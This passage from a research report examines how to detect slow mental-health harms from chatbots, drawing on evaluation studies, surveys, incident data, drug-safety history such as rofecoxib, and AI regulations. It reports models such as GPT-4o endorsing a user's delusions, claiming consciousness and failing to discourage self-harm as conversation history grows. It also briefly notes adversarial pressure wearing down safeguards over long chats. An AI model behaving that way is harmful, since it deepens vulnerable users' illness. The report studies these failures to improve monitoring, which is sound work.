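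Sharma and colleagues' rates also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, although 0.076 percent and 0.07 percent look almost the same. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness during a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could distort someone's beliefs. A person who has 30 conversations in a week can appear only once in OpenAI's count but up to 30 times in the other.

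To study the trend over time, Sharma and colleagues had to switch to rated conversations, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary ones. They classified more than 500,000 of these, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They applied the same classifier to every month, so changes in the classifier cannot explain the rise.

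The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, but it built up over several months, whereas a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. People discussed more personal subjects over the year, but this explains only part of the trend, because the share also increased within the riskiest subjects. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger part of the rated sample. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any one cause.

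The study examined each conversation separately, which is also the main weakness of most automated monitoring. It therefore could not detect whether the same person returned every night with a stronger belief. Conversations that distorted beliefs usually escalated from one exchange to the next, but the study cannot show whether the escalation continued over weeks.

### What happens to a model in a long conversation

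One way to simulate a long conversation is to write the earlier messages in advance. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models this way in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. In a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT, one researcher played "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who gradually comes to believe he lives in a computer simulation. The story drew on published cases and consultations with psychiatrists. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

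The researchers then gave each model a set of risky messages from Lee, such as one saying he planned to stop his psychiatric medication. They presented the messages with no conversation history, the first 50 turns, or all 116, as though the model had written the earlier replies. Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 for risk, such as accepting the delusion, and for safety, such as directing Lee to help.

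| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. It denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but claimed to be an emerging mind when it had the full history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead intervened more strongly as the evidence of Lee's illness accumulated. A one-message test would have flagged Grok, which scored 1.65 even without any history, but would have missed most of the risk from GPT-4o.

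All five models had the same history, which makes the comparison between them fair. But that history was a single invented story, and the researchers collected only one answer to most prompts. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises the study for using an adaptive script, which is less controlled than a fixed one. The models also inherited replies that ChatGPT had written, so a model that would never have encouraged Lee might behave differently in a conversation of its own.

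*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. The researchers selected 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from transcripts provided by 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Each model tested wrote a new reply to every user message in the excerpts, and another model checked each reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love.

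A longer history again made several behaviours worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, which rose to 41.1 percent after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for similar behaviour in the earlier replies.

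Newer models were not always better. Delusion-related behaviour appeared in 32.3 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, about 50 percent of GPT-4o's and 15.6 percent of GPT-5.4's. Because every model answered the same messages, the test works as a fixed baseline and can show whether a model is worse than a version from years earlier.

The test may still underestimate harmful behaviour in real use. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the selected conversations, 50.3 percent of its replies contained delusion-related behaviour, compared with 86.2 percent of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had also written. A drop was to be expected, because the researchers had selected the conversations for their harmful replies. But the original chatbot may also have had a different version of the model, other instructions or memories of previous conversations. The test includes no memory system,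 although Juniper and many other products have one. The judge also introduces error, since the method agreed with human labels only 77.9 percent of the time.

Some tests use an artificial user who responds to what the chatbot writes. The largest such test on mental health is SIM-VAIL, which researchers at the University of Oxford, University College London and the UK AI Security Institute published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, SIM-VAIL tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations of up to ten turns. Each of the 30 artificial users had a vulnerability, such as psychosis or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and an aim, such as getting the chatbot to agree with them. Concerns were greatest for users with psychosis or mania.

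*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, a summary by the lead author, Veith Weilnhammer, reports that risk accumulated over the turns of a conversation and that reducing one kind of risk could increase another. A safety team that tracks only one score could therefore make a model less likely to support delusions without noticing that it had become worse for someone with a compulsion. SIM-VAIL's ten-turn conversations take only a few minutes, so it tests how risk builds within a conversation, not over months of use.

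An artificial user can behave unlike a distressed person. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had an artificial user keep pressing three openly available models for dangerous medical advice or information about weapons. The models answered safely 85 to 100 percent of the time at first, but only 15 to 44 percent by the 101st message. Lee did not try to defeat any safeguards, so these rates do not apply to him. Bentley describes a test of suicide risk called VERA-MH, for which different judging models gave stable ratings. That stability does not help if the artificial users are unrealistic, and clinicians had mixed opinions about how realistic they were.

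In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations where people asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. It had based the test conversations on real situations and chosen ones where a model was likely to fail. The company had admitted in August that reliability declined in long conversations, and this result suggests that the problem was at least partly fixable. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and a model that refuses to give instructions may still agree with a delusion.

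OpenAI's October figures also allow a rough comparison of test scores with real use. In its automated test of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 73 percent with the August version of GPT-5 to 8 percent with the October version, a reduction of 89 percent. OpenAI estimated a 65 percent reduction in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94 percent in the test and about 80 percent in traffic. For suicide and self-harm, they were 61 percent in the test and 65 percent in traffic. The tests deliberately include hard cases, so the results are unlikely to match exactly, but a team that assumed the psychosis and mania test result applied to real use would have expected more improvement than OpenAI estimated in traffic.

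Disagreement among experts would limit even a perfect judge. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a difference of two or three points between versions may depend on who was grading.

### Why a new account is a poor test

Researchers usually send test messages through a programming interface, while most people use an app that adds its own instructions, memory and safety systems. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two, using 56 conversations of 20 turns, and notes that researchers almost never test the app. When outsiders test the app, they normally open a new account, which may also change the results.

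A recent example is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI released on 18 August 2026 with a feature that notifies parents about dangerous conversations. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and published its findings on 6 October. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* reports that the testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. No parent received a notification during sessions of up to an hour.

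The testers did receive four notifications in their broader work, all from accounts with longer histories. Three were about suicide or self-harm and one was about an eating disorder. OpenAI replied that parents cannot receive notifications until three hours after the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media accepted that some of its accounts were within that period but said others were not, and stood by its findings.

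The three-hour rule explains only some of the silence. The system may also need several conversations to detect that a teenager is in danger, which would reduce false alarms but leave a new user unprotected on the first evening. Four notifications are too few to decide between these explanations. In either case, a test with new accounts would underestimate how well the feature works for established users, but it would correctly measure what happens to a teenager who writes about suicide an hour after signing up.

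If a model's replies get worse as a user's history accumulates, as GPT-4o's did in Nicholls and colleagues' test, testing it on a new account makes it look safer than it is for someone who has used it all year. In the October tests, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. The results do not show whether it would have missed more or fewer after months of conversation.

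Outsiders can build realistic accounts by using them regularly, but an account with six months of history takes six months to prepare. They would also need several spare accounts, because a test about suicide becomes part of an account's history and may affect every later test on that account.

### User surveys

A survey can collect information that no conversation log contains, such as whether someone has seen a friend this week. Measuring a small change that affects many people also requires far fewer participants than searching for rare crises. With the same 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, a team needs about 390 people per group to detect a small effect (a Cohen's d of 0.2) and about 6,300 per group to detect an effect of 0.05. An app with 200,000 users could recruit either number, though it has too few users to detect a 20 percent rise in psychosis.

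Surveys are therefore better at detecting gradual withdrawal from friends than delusions. Someone who believes that Juniper has chosen him for a mission may report that his life has never had more meaning. People in crisis are also unlikely to fill in a survey. Rare harms barely change average scores, even when they are severe. If one user in 1,000 lost three full points on a seven-point wellbeing scale, the average would fall by 0.003 points.

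How soon a survey can reveal a harm depends on how long a period its questions cover and how often people have to answer them. Questions about a long period, like those in Folk and Dunn's survey, make it hard to tell when a change happened, while weekly questions annoy people until they stop responding. Surveys also need a baseline from before people began using the chatbot, which developers rarely have because they start asking only after someone has raised a concern. Outside researchers can recruit participants without a developer's help, but they usually have to rely on participants' memory of how much they used the chatbot. Only the developer can match answers to actual use, and it needs users' consent to do so.

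### Complaints and incident reports

Unlike the signals listed above, complaints begin with a harm someone has recognised. They can include details nobody thought to measure, and relatives can report on behalf of a person who sees nothing wrong. Complaints arrive after long and irregular delays, as shown by the lawsuits against OpenAI and the 185 accounts the Human Line Project collected.

Counting reports is a poor way to track trends in harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of reported incidents depends on how willing people are to report them, how many people use the system and how often it causes harm. If complaints about Juniper rise from 10 to 20 a month while its users double, complaints per user have not changed. If a newspaper article about Juniper also made users more willing to report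 that month, the true rate of harm may even have fallen.

One case study concerns conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it. A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection made mostly from news reports, found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025, it found 12 entries, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 described individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composites, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of cases rose mostly because of a change in what the entries counted. Such totals can therefore make a company that publishes an honest estimate of its problem appear to have caused a sudden surge in cases, and make one that publishes nothing appear safe.

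Mengesha and colleagues note that news coverage favours dramatic events reported in English and tends to leave out chronic, diffuse harms. A suicide may reach a newspaper within weeks, but a woman who has slowly stopped seeing her sister will probably never appear in a database. Developers receive private complaints that the databases lack, but outsiders cannot tell how many there are or what happened to them.

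Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating exposure and harm separately, then comparing their trends. They also allow an analyst to conclude that the evidence is too weak to classify a trend. This option would be useful in review meetings, where people can easily conclude from a lack of complaints that nothing is wrong.

### Clinical records

Hospital and psychiatric records contain the most reliable evidence that someone became seriously ill. A clinician has examined the person, and the record may include earlier episodes, medication and drug use, details that other signals usually lack. But people may wait months to seek treatment, and many never do.

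The records also have no code to search for. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) explains that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis and that the scale of the problem remains unclear. A woman who enters hospital with a delusion that began in conversations with Juniper will receive a general diagnosis. Her notes will mention her chatbot use only if somebody asked about it and recorded the answer. Once psychiatrists start asking routinely, the number of recorded cases will rise even if the number of ill people stays the same.

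Health services could watch for a rise in first admissions for psychosis after a major change to a widely used chatbot. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* cites evidence that a disproportionate number of the reported cases are first episodes, so a study limited to existing patients would miss many of them. But a national rise could have other causes, and a small effect would not show up in a national total. To connect admissions with a particular version, someone would have to link medical records to chat logs. Hospitals hold the records and developers hold the logs, and both have good reasons not to share them without consent.

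### Do the early scores predict harm in people?

To show that a score gives early warning, researchers would have to record it first, then follow the same users long enough to see who got worse. They would also need to include users with low scores and account for how well everyone was at the start. None of the studies of classifiers and simulated conversations described above did this. Nicholls and colleagues had no human participants, and SIM-VAIL's patients were artificial.

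*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) found that models that reinforced delusions more also enabled harm more, with a correlation of 0.77. Both scores rate what the model wrote, so the correlation shows that two kinds of bad reply tend to occur together, not that either makes people ill. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual harm became more common as attachment or dependence became more severe. But the same classifier judged both from the same conversation, so an error in one judgement could easily affect the other.

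*DelusionEval* has the strongest link to real harm because its conversations came from people who experienced it, but it has no comparison group. If chatbots also endorsed strange beliefs in thousands of conversations that ended well, that behaviour would be a weak predictor of who becomes ill. Moore and colleagues caution against treating a good result as evidence that a model is clinically safe.

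The randomised trials provide partial and mixed evidence on milder effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives, so a sycophancy score may help predict later wellbeing. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer versions of the AI increased attachment but had no measurable effect on emotional health after four weeks. Attachment may take longer to cause harm, or it may be harmless for most people, so treating it as proof of coming harm would go beyond the evidence.

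This uncertainty matters more for good scores than for bad ones. Juniper's team can fix a model that helps someone stop taking psychiatric medication without first running a six-month study, because the reply is dangerous in itself. But if the next version endorses half as many delusions in testing, the team still does not know whether fewer of its users are becoming ill.

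## What do drug safety and online experiments show about delayed effects?

Drug regulators have decades of experience with harms that become clear only after a product has reached millions of people. Companies that run large websites have less experience with harm, but they know how to measure habits that form over months. Chatbot developers could borrow methods from both fields. A well-documented failure in drug safety involved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx for more than five years before withdrawing it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

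### How regulators watch a medicine after approval

The oldest method is spontaneous reporting, in which doctors and patients notify a national centre when they suspect that a medicine has harmed someone. If a healthy 30-year-old's liver fails a week after she starts a new drug, her doctor will wonder about the drug, but a heart attack in a 74-year-old with arthritis needs no special explanation. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious reactions go unreported. They add that these systems are poor at detecting delayed harms and harms that are already common. Loneliness and depression are common too, so few people would think to blame a chatbot for them.

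The second method is the periodic safety update report, in which a company reassesses a medicine's benefits and risks. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* sets out the EU's standard schedule. A company reports every six months from authorisation until two years after the medicine first goes on sale in the EU, then once a year for two years, and then every three years. Each report covers the latest interval but also includes cumulative tables of adverse reactions, so each review draws on a longer period of data even as reviews become less frequent.

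EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* explains that a legally binding list, updated monthly, overrides this standard schedule for many active substances. Authorities can also demand a report at any time. Reasons for more frequent reports include a new use for the medicine, growing use by children or pregnant women, and signs of misuse or dependency. Changes to the list normally take effect after six months, but EMA's *Introductory cover note to the List of European Union reference dates* (2019) allows for extra reports in the meantime. The EU is replacing its pharmaceutical laws, and *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by DG SANTE, the European Commission's health department, says most of the new rules should apply from late 2028 but announces no change to the reporting intervals.

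Even after a prompt report, a decision can take more than three months. For a medicine with EU-wide authorisation, the lead assessor has 60 days to write a preliminary assessment. The company and other experts can comment until day 90, the assessor revises the text by day 105, and a committee then decides at its next meeting whether to recommend changing, suspending or revoking the authorisation.

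In active surveillance, the third method, researchers search health records for harm instead of waiting for someone to suspect it. They can compare people who took a medicine with people who did not, or compare different periods of the same person's life.

### What the rofecoxib trials found

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib in May 1999. Merck had developed it to relieve pain with less stomach damage than older drugs, and tested this in the VIGOR trial. As *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes, the trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the digestive system. But according to *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, people who took it had 2.37 times the risk of cardiovascular events (95 percent confidence interval 1.39 to 4.06).

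VIGOR had no placebo group, so this result could mean either that rofecoxib harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it, as aspirin does. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent 58 percent of events (1 − 1/2.37). At the low end of the confidence interval, 28 percent would have been enough, so the naproxen explanation, which favored Merck, was possible.

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* states that the FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and that new warnings appeared on the label in April 2002. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the FDA to ask for further safety trials, but that the agency required only the label changes.

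The answer came from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent bowel polyps from returning. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported on 2,586 patients who took either 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day (half the dose in VIGOR) or a placebo.

| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
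|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a confirmed blood-clot event, such as a heart attack or stroke | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Stopped treatment early | 32% | 25% |
| Deaths | 10 | 10 |

The risk with rofecoxib was 1.92 times the risk with placebo (1.19 to 3.11), and this time a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference. An independent safety board had been reviewing the data periodically, without a formal stopping rule. The trial ended on 30 September 2004, about two months early, on the advice of the board and the steering committee, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide.

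Moslemzadeh and colleagues write that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events. The figure comes from multiplying the APPROVe trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients by the 80 million people who had used the drug. This assumes all 80 million took it for about as long as the trial's patients, who averaged 2.4 years, so the true number is probably much lower.

### Did the risk begin only after 18 months?

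Bresalier and colleagues reported that the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months and diverged only afterwards. If this was right, the harm from rofecoxib took a long time to appear, and earlier reviews could hardly have found it. It would also suggest that the drug had not harmed people who took it for less than 18 months. Patient Care, a medical news site, reports that Merck and its lawyers embraced the 18-month threshold.

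The evidence for a delayed effect was weak from the start. The researchers divided the trial at 18 months only after seeing the data. If rofecoxib had nearly doubled the risk from the first day, the first 18 months would have produced roughly 27 events with rofecoxib and 14 with placebo. That difference of 13 is only about twice the variation expected by chance (the square root of 41, or about six), so modest chance variation could have hidden an early harm.

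The trial also counted only events during treatment or within 14 days of the last dose. If someone's blood pressure rose in the third month and they stopped taking rofecoxib, then had a heart attack in the fifth month, the heart attack would not have been counted. This was a realistic concern because hypertension led 25 people to stop taking rofecoxib, compared with seven on placebo. When the journal corrected the paper in 2006, HealthDay reported a warning from the statistician Stephen Lagakos that such early departures might have biased the estimates. In a letter published with the correction, the cardiologist Steven Nissen wrote that the groups generally began to diverge within four to six months.

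*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, reports at least a year of follow-up after treatment ended for 84 percent of patients. It used a slightly different set of outcomes, including deaths from bleeding or unknown causes, and found 59 cases with rofecoxib and 34 with placebo. The relative risk was 1.79 and did not change substantially over time. The data were compatible with a risk that began early and lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug.

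It is still unclear how early the risk began. In British health records, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a higher risk only among people who had taken rofecoxib continuously for more than three months. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* cites other studies that suggested a higher risk within the first 30 days. Either way, little evidence now supports a delay of 18 months. The harm emerged slowly mainly because it took years to distinguish from chance. A review that followed too few people, or stopped following them when they quit the drug, could make this slow detection look like a delayed effect.

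Drug researchers keep people who quit treatment in the results by using an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone according to the treatment they originally received. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) describe three Merck trials of rofecoxib in people with Alzheimer's disease. Those trials allowed this analysis for deaths because the researchers kept following most patients after they stopped taking the drug.

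### Could anyone have known earlier?

Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib with a total of 20,152 participants. By December 2000, 21 of these trials had finished. In those 21 trials combined, people taking rofecoxib already had 2.18 times the rate of deaths and blood-clot events of people taking a placebo, according to HealthDay.

Merck disputed the pooled analysis. Its chief executive had told the US Senate in 2004 that the combined trials showed no difference in confirmed heart events until APPROVe, according to Medical Xpress (2009). MDedge quotes a Merck spokesman who called the analysis flawed, and notes that all its authors were or had been consultants for people suing the company. That is a reason to check the analysis, but Merck also had a stake in the outcome.

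Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counted, since Ross's team included deaths from any cause. Counting only confirmed events makes each case more credible but leaves fewer cases with which to detect a difference. In APPROVe, doctors reported serious clot events in 77 patients on rofecoxib and 44 on placebo, and expert committees confirmed 46 and 26. Confirmation removed about 40 percent of the cases in each group and left the ratio between the groups almost unchanged. A safety team that waits for a psychiatrist to confirm every report of a delusion would face the same trade-off.

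Moslemzadeh and colleagues asked how soon rofecoxib's cardiovascular harm would have shown up in the records of British general practitioners. They matched 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not, and compared how recently each person had received a prescription. This method detected a higher risk after three years of sales. They also compared each affected person's prescriptions in the three months before the event with the same person's prescriptions in earlier three-month periods, which detected a risk after two years. Neither method found a significant difference after one year.

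The two-year result may be too optimistic. While a drug's sales are growing, a person is more likely to be taking it in a recent period than in an earlier one even if it is harmless, which can make it look dangerous. Comparing a chatbot user's heavy use before a crisis with their lighter use a year earlier would have the same weakness. Both the British study and the pooled analysis were also done after researchers knew to look at the heart, whereas a surveillance team in 2001 would have had to check many possible harms and deal with false alarms.

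Still, earlier detection would not necessarily have led to earlier withdrawal. The FDA had a warning 13 months after approving rofecoxib, but the drug stayed on sale for another four years and three months. Extra review meetings would have covered the same ambiguous trial. A new trial designed to measure heart attacks and strokes, with an agreed result that would end sales, could have settled the question, but nobody with the power to require one did. Today's EU schedule would not have forced a decision either. Under it, a drug launched in May 1999 would have had its sixth routine report after launch in May 2003 and its seventh in May 2006, unless an authority had asked for more.

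### Weekly checks on vaccines

Vaccine researchers can find some harms much faster. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink connects the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with the records of several large healthcare organisations. Analysts list possible harms in advance and decide how soon after vaccination each would occur. Each week they compare the number of cases with the expected number, using limits that allow for repeated looks at the data, much as group-sequential trials do.

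In one early success, the weekly checks flagged seizures in one-year-olds who had received a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein et al., 2010) then compared about 83,000 children who had received this combined vaccine with about 376,000 who had received the same protection in two injections on the same day. Seizures with fever were twice as common seven to ten days after the combined vaccine, which meant about one extra case for every 2,300 doses. The committee that advises the CDC on vaccines had withdrawn its preference for the combined vaccine in February 2008, before the full study appeared.

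The system also flags possible harms that other data do not confirm. In January 2023, the CDC and the FDA announced that it had flagged a possible increase in strokes among people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's updated Covid-19 booster. Other databases showed no such increase, and the agencies did not change their advice.

Weekly checks work here because a vaccination happens on a known date and its suspected effects usually follow within days or weeks. The stroke analysis compared the first three weeks after vaccination with the next three. This comparison is efficient for detecting a brief risk, but it would mostly miss a harm that built up steadily over a year, because that harm would affect both periods almost equally. Juniper's team could use this method to detect crises that occur within days of a new release. To detect a gradual loss of friends, the team would need a comparison group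 with no exposure.

### How websites measure slow habits

Novelty effects often distort online experiments. People respond strongly to a change because it is new, then lose interest. They can also dislike an unfamiliar design at first and later grow used to it. Kirk and colleagues saw both patterns, as people tired of warm chatbots and grew to like cold ones more.

Running the test for longer helps, but a simple before-and-after comparison still can't separate changes in users' habits from other changes over the same period, such as the season. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, solved this problem for advertisements on Google's search pages. They asked whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, and whether people start looking again when the advertisements improve.

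In one experimental design, two random groups see different advertisements for weeks or months, and then both see the same ones. If the groups still click at different rates, the difference must come from what they learned earlier. The design's weakness is that it measures this effect only after the treatment ends, when people may already be losing the habit.

A second design measures the effect during the experiment. One group sees the new advertisements every day, while a fresh random sample of other users sees them for a single day. On day 60, both groups see the same pages, but only the first has 60 days of experience with the advertisements. If the experienced group clicked on 9.5 percent of the advertisements and the fresh group on 10 percent (invented figures), the habit would have reduced clicks by 5 percent.

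Hohnhold and colleagues found that people did adjust, depending on the relevance of the advertisements and the quality of the pages they linked to. In response, Google gave quality more weight in the auction that selects advertisements and halved the number of advertisements in mobile search. A short test that measured only revenue would have counted against halving the number, because fewer advertisements bring in less money at first. Once it considered long-term effects, Google could expect little or no lasting loss.

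The second design would be difficult to use with Juniper. Users who get a more flattering companion for one day still have months of history with the ordinary one, and the sudden change of personality might itself upset them. A holdback group is easier to arrange. The developer withholds a change from randomly chosen users for several months while everyone else receives it. If two percent of Juniper's million users were held back and a third of the group answered a survey, the team would have about 6,600 responses, enough to detect an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations.

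Because Juniper changes every two weeks, a group that kept January's version until July would be 13 releases behind, and the comparison would measure the combined effect of all 13. A team needs this to detect gradual drift, but it couldn't tell from the comparison which release was responsible. Keeping an old version running also costs money, and the developer could not fairly withhold a fix for a known danger. Some harm is also unavoidable, because the experiment can detect a slow harm in the other 98 percent of users only after it has occurred.

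### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. *Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trials, notes that there is pressure to use surrogates because they make trials smaller and shorter. Hohnhold and colleagues similarly used short-term measures of advertisement quality to predict long-term clicking.

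A treatment can improve a surrogate measure but worsen the outcome that measure is meant to predict, because the treatment also affects the outcome in other ways. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with sudden death, so doctors used drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs in patients whose heartbeat had already become more regular while taking them. In the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

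*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) combines several early measurements to make this kind of failure less likely. Researchers first use data on people whose long-term outcomes are known to build a formula that predicts those outcomes from the early measurements. They then apply the formula to a new experiment that has run only for a short time. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

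Suppose that Juniper's earlier users suggest this formula:

predicted loneliness after a year = 2 + 0.05 × (hours of use per week) − 0.2 × (meetings with friends per week).

A month after a new release, the test group averages seven hours of use and 2.8 meetings with friends a week, compared with five hours and 3 meetings in the control group. The predicted increase in loneliness is 0.05 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.14 points.

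The method assumes that, once researchers know a person's early measurements, knowing which version that person used would not help them predict the later outcome. This assumption fails if the release harms people in a way the measurements do not capture. For example, users might meet their friends just as often but stop confiding in them. It also fails if the release changes a measurement without changing the outcome that measurement used to predict. If long sessions used to be a sign of loneliness and a new voice feature makes everyone's sessions longer, the formula will wrongly predict more loneliness. The old relationship between the early and late measurements must also still hold for the new users.

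Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California. Employment during the first year and a half was enough to predict the programme's average effect on employment over nine years. They could check the prediction because the nine years had already passed. Chatbot researchers don't yet have long-term records of dependence or delusions, so they would have to wait the full period for the first version they studied, but they could use those results to predict the effects of later versions sooner.

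### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Rofecoxib was the same substance in 2004 as in 1999, so researchers could pool patients from those five years. Juniper's team cannot do the same across different versions. The EU's practice of lengthening the time between reviews makes sense only because what is learned about a drug one year still applies to the tablets sold the next. The EMA treats a significant change to a medicine as a reason to review it more often. By that standard, a frequently updated chatbot would struggle to qualify for reviews as infrequent as once a year.

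Drug doses are easier to compare than conversations, but records of them are imperfect. Moslemzadeh and colleagues knew what doctors had prescribed but not what patients had taken, and they assumed 28 days where the length of a prescription was missing. A chatbot's logs record every message and the minute it arrived, but they have no unit of dose, because an hour spent planning a holiday is not the same exposure as an hour spent discussing a secret mission. A chatbot also responds to the user's mood, while a drug's ingredients stay the same, so it is harder to tell whether the chatbot's replies worsened someone's condition or reflected it.

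The largest difference between studying drugs and studying chatbots is in the outcomes. Heart attacks have agreed definitions and usually leave a medical record, so committees could confirm them without knowing which drug a patient had taken. Doctors never see many of the suspected harms of chatbots, such as a lapsed friendship.

Unlike Merck, developers can assign hundreds of thousands of people to different versions of a product at little cost, so they could run far larger trials than APPROVe if they also measured how people were doing. They could keep monitoring for harm after they retire a product. When a medicine leaves the EU market, the EMA encourages its former seller to keep collecting reports of suspected reactions, partly because some appear late.

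## What review intervals do laws, standards and company policies set?

Laws and company policies on AI mostly give developers a few days to report a serious incident and about a year to review their own safety rules. None of the rules in the table below requires a developer to follow the same users for months, so Juniper's safety team could comply with all of them without collecting the evidence needed to detect a slow harm.

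After a high-risk AI system goes on sale, Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires its provider (usually the developer) to monitor it, and Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to meet them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover catastrophic risks, while California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the companies' own rules on catastrophic risk.

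| Rule | Interval | Triggering events | Harms covered | Who reviews | Who sees the result | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | None fixed | None named | Failure to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Provider | Authorities, through the technical documentation | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
| AI Act, Article 73 | None | Serious incident: 15 days to report, ten for a death, two for the widest harms | Death and serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Provider | National authority or the EU's AI Office | As for Article 72 |
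| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Safety framework every 12 months; reports on the most capable models every six | Serious incidents and material changes in risk | Large-scale risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation | Provider, sometimes with outside evaluators | AI Office | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Framework every year; summaries of risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule | New or substantially modified model; critical safety incident, within 15 days | Catastrophic risk | Developer | Public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
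| California SB 243 (2025) | Report every year from July 2027 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content shown to minors | Operator | Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework every year | Safety incident, within 72 hours | Catastrophic risk | Developer | State regulator | January 2027 |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Risk Report every three to six months | A significantly more capable model | Catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons or sabotage by AI | Company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Public, with some passages removed | February 2026 |
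| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 version | Framework every year | New models with greater capabilities | Severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or self-improving AI | Internal advisory group and company leaders | Public, in summary | April 2025 |

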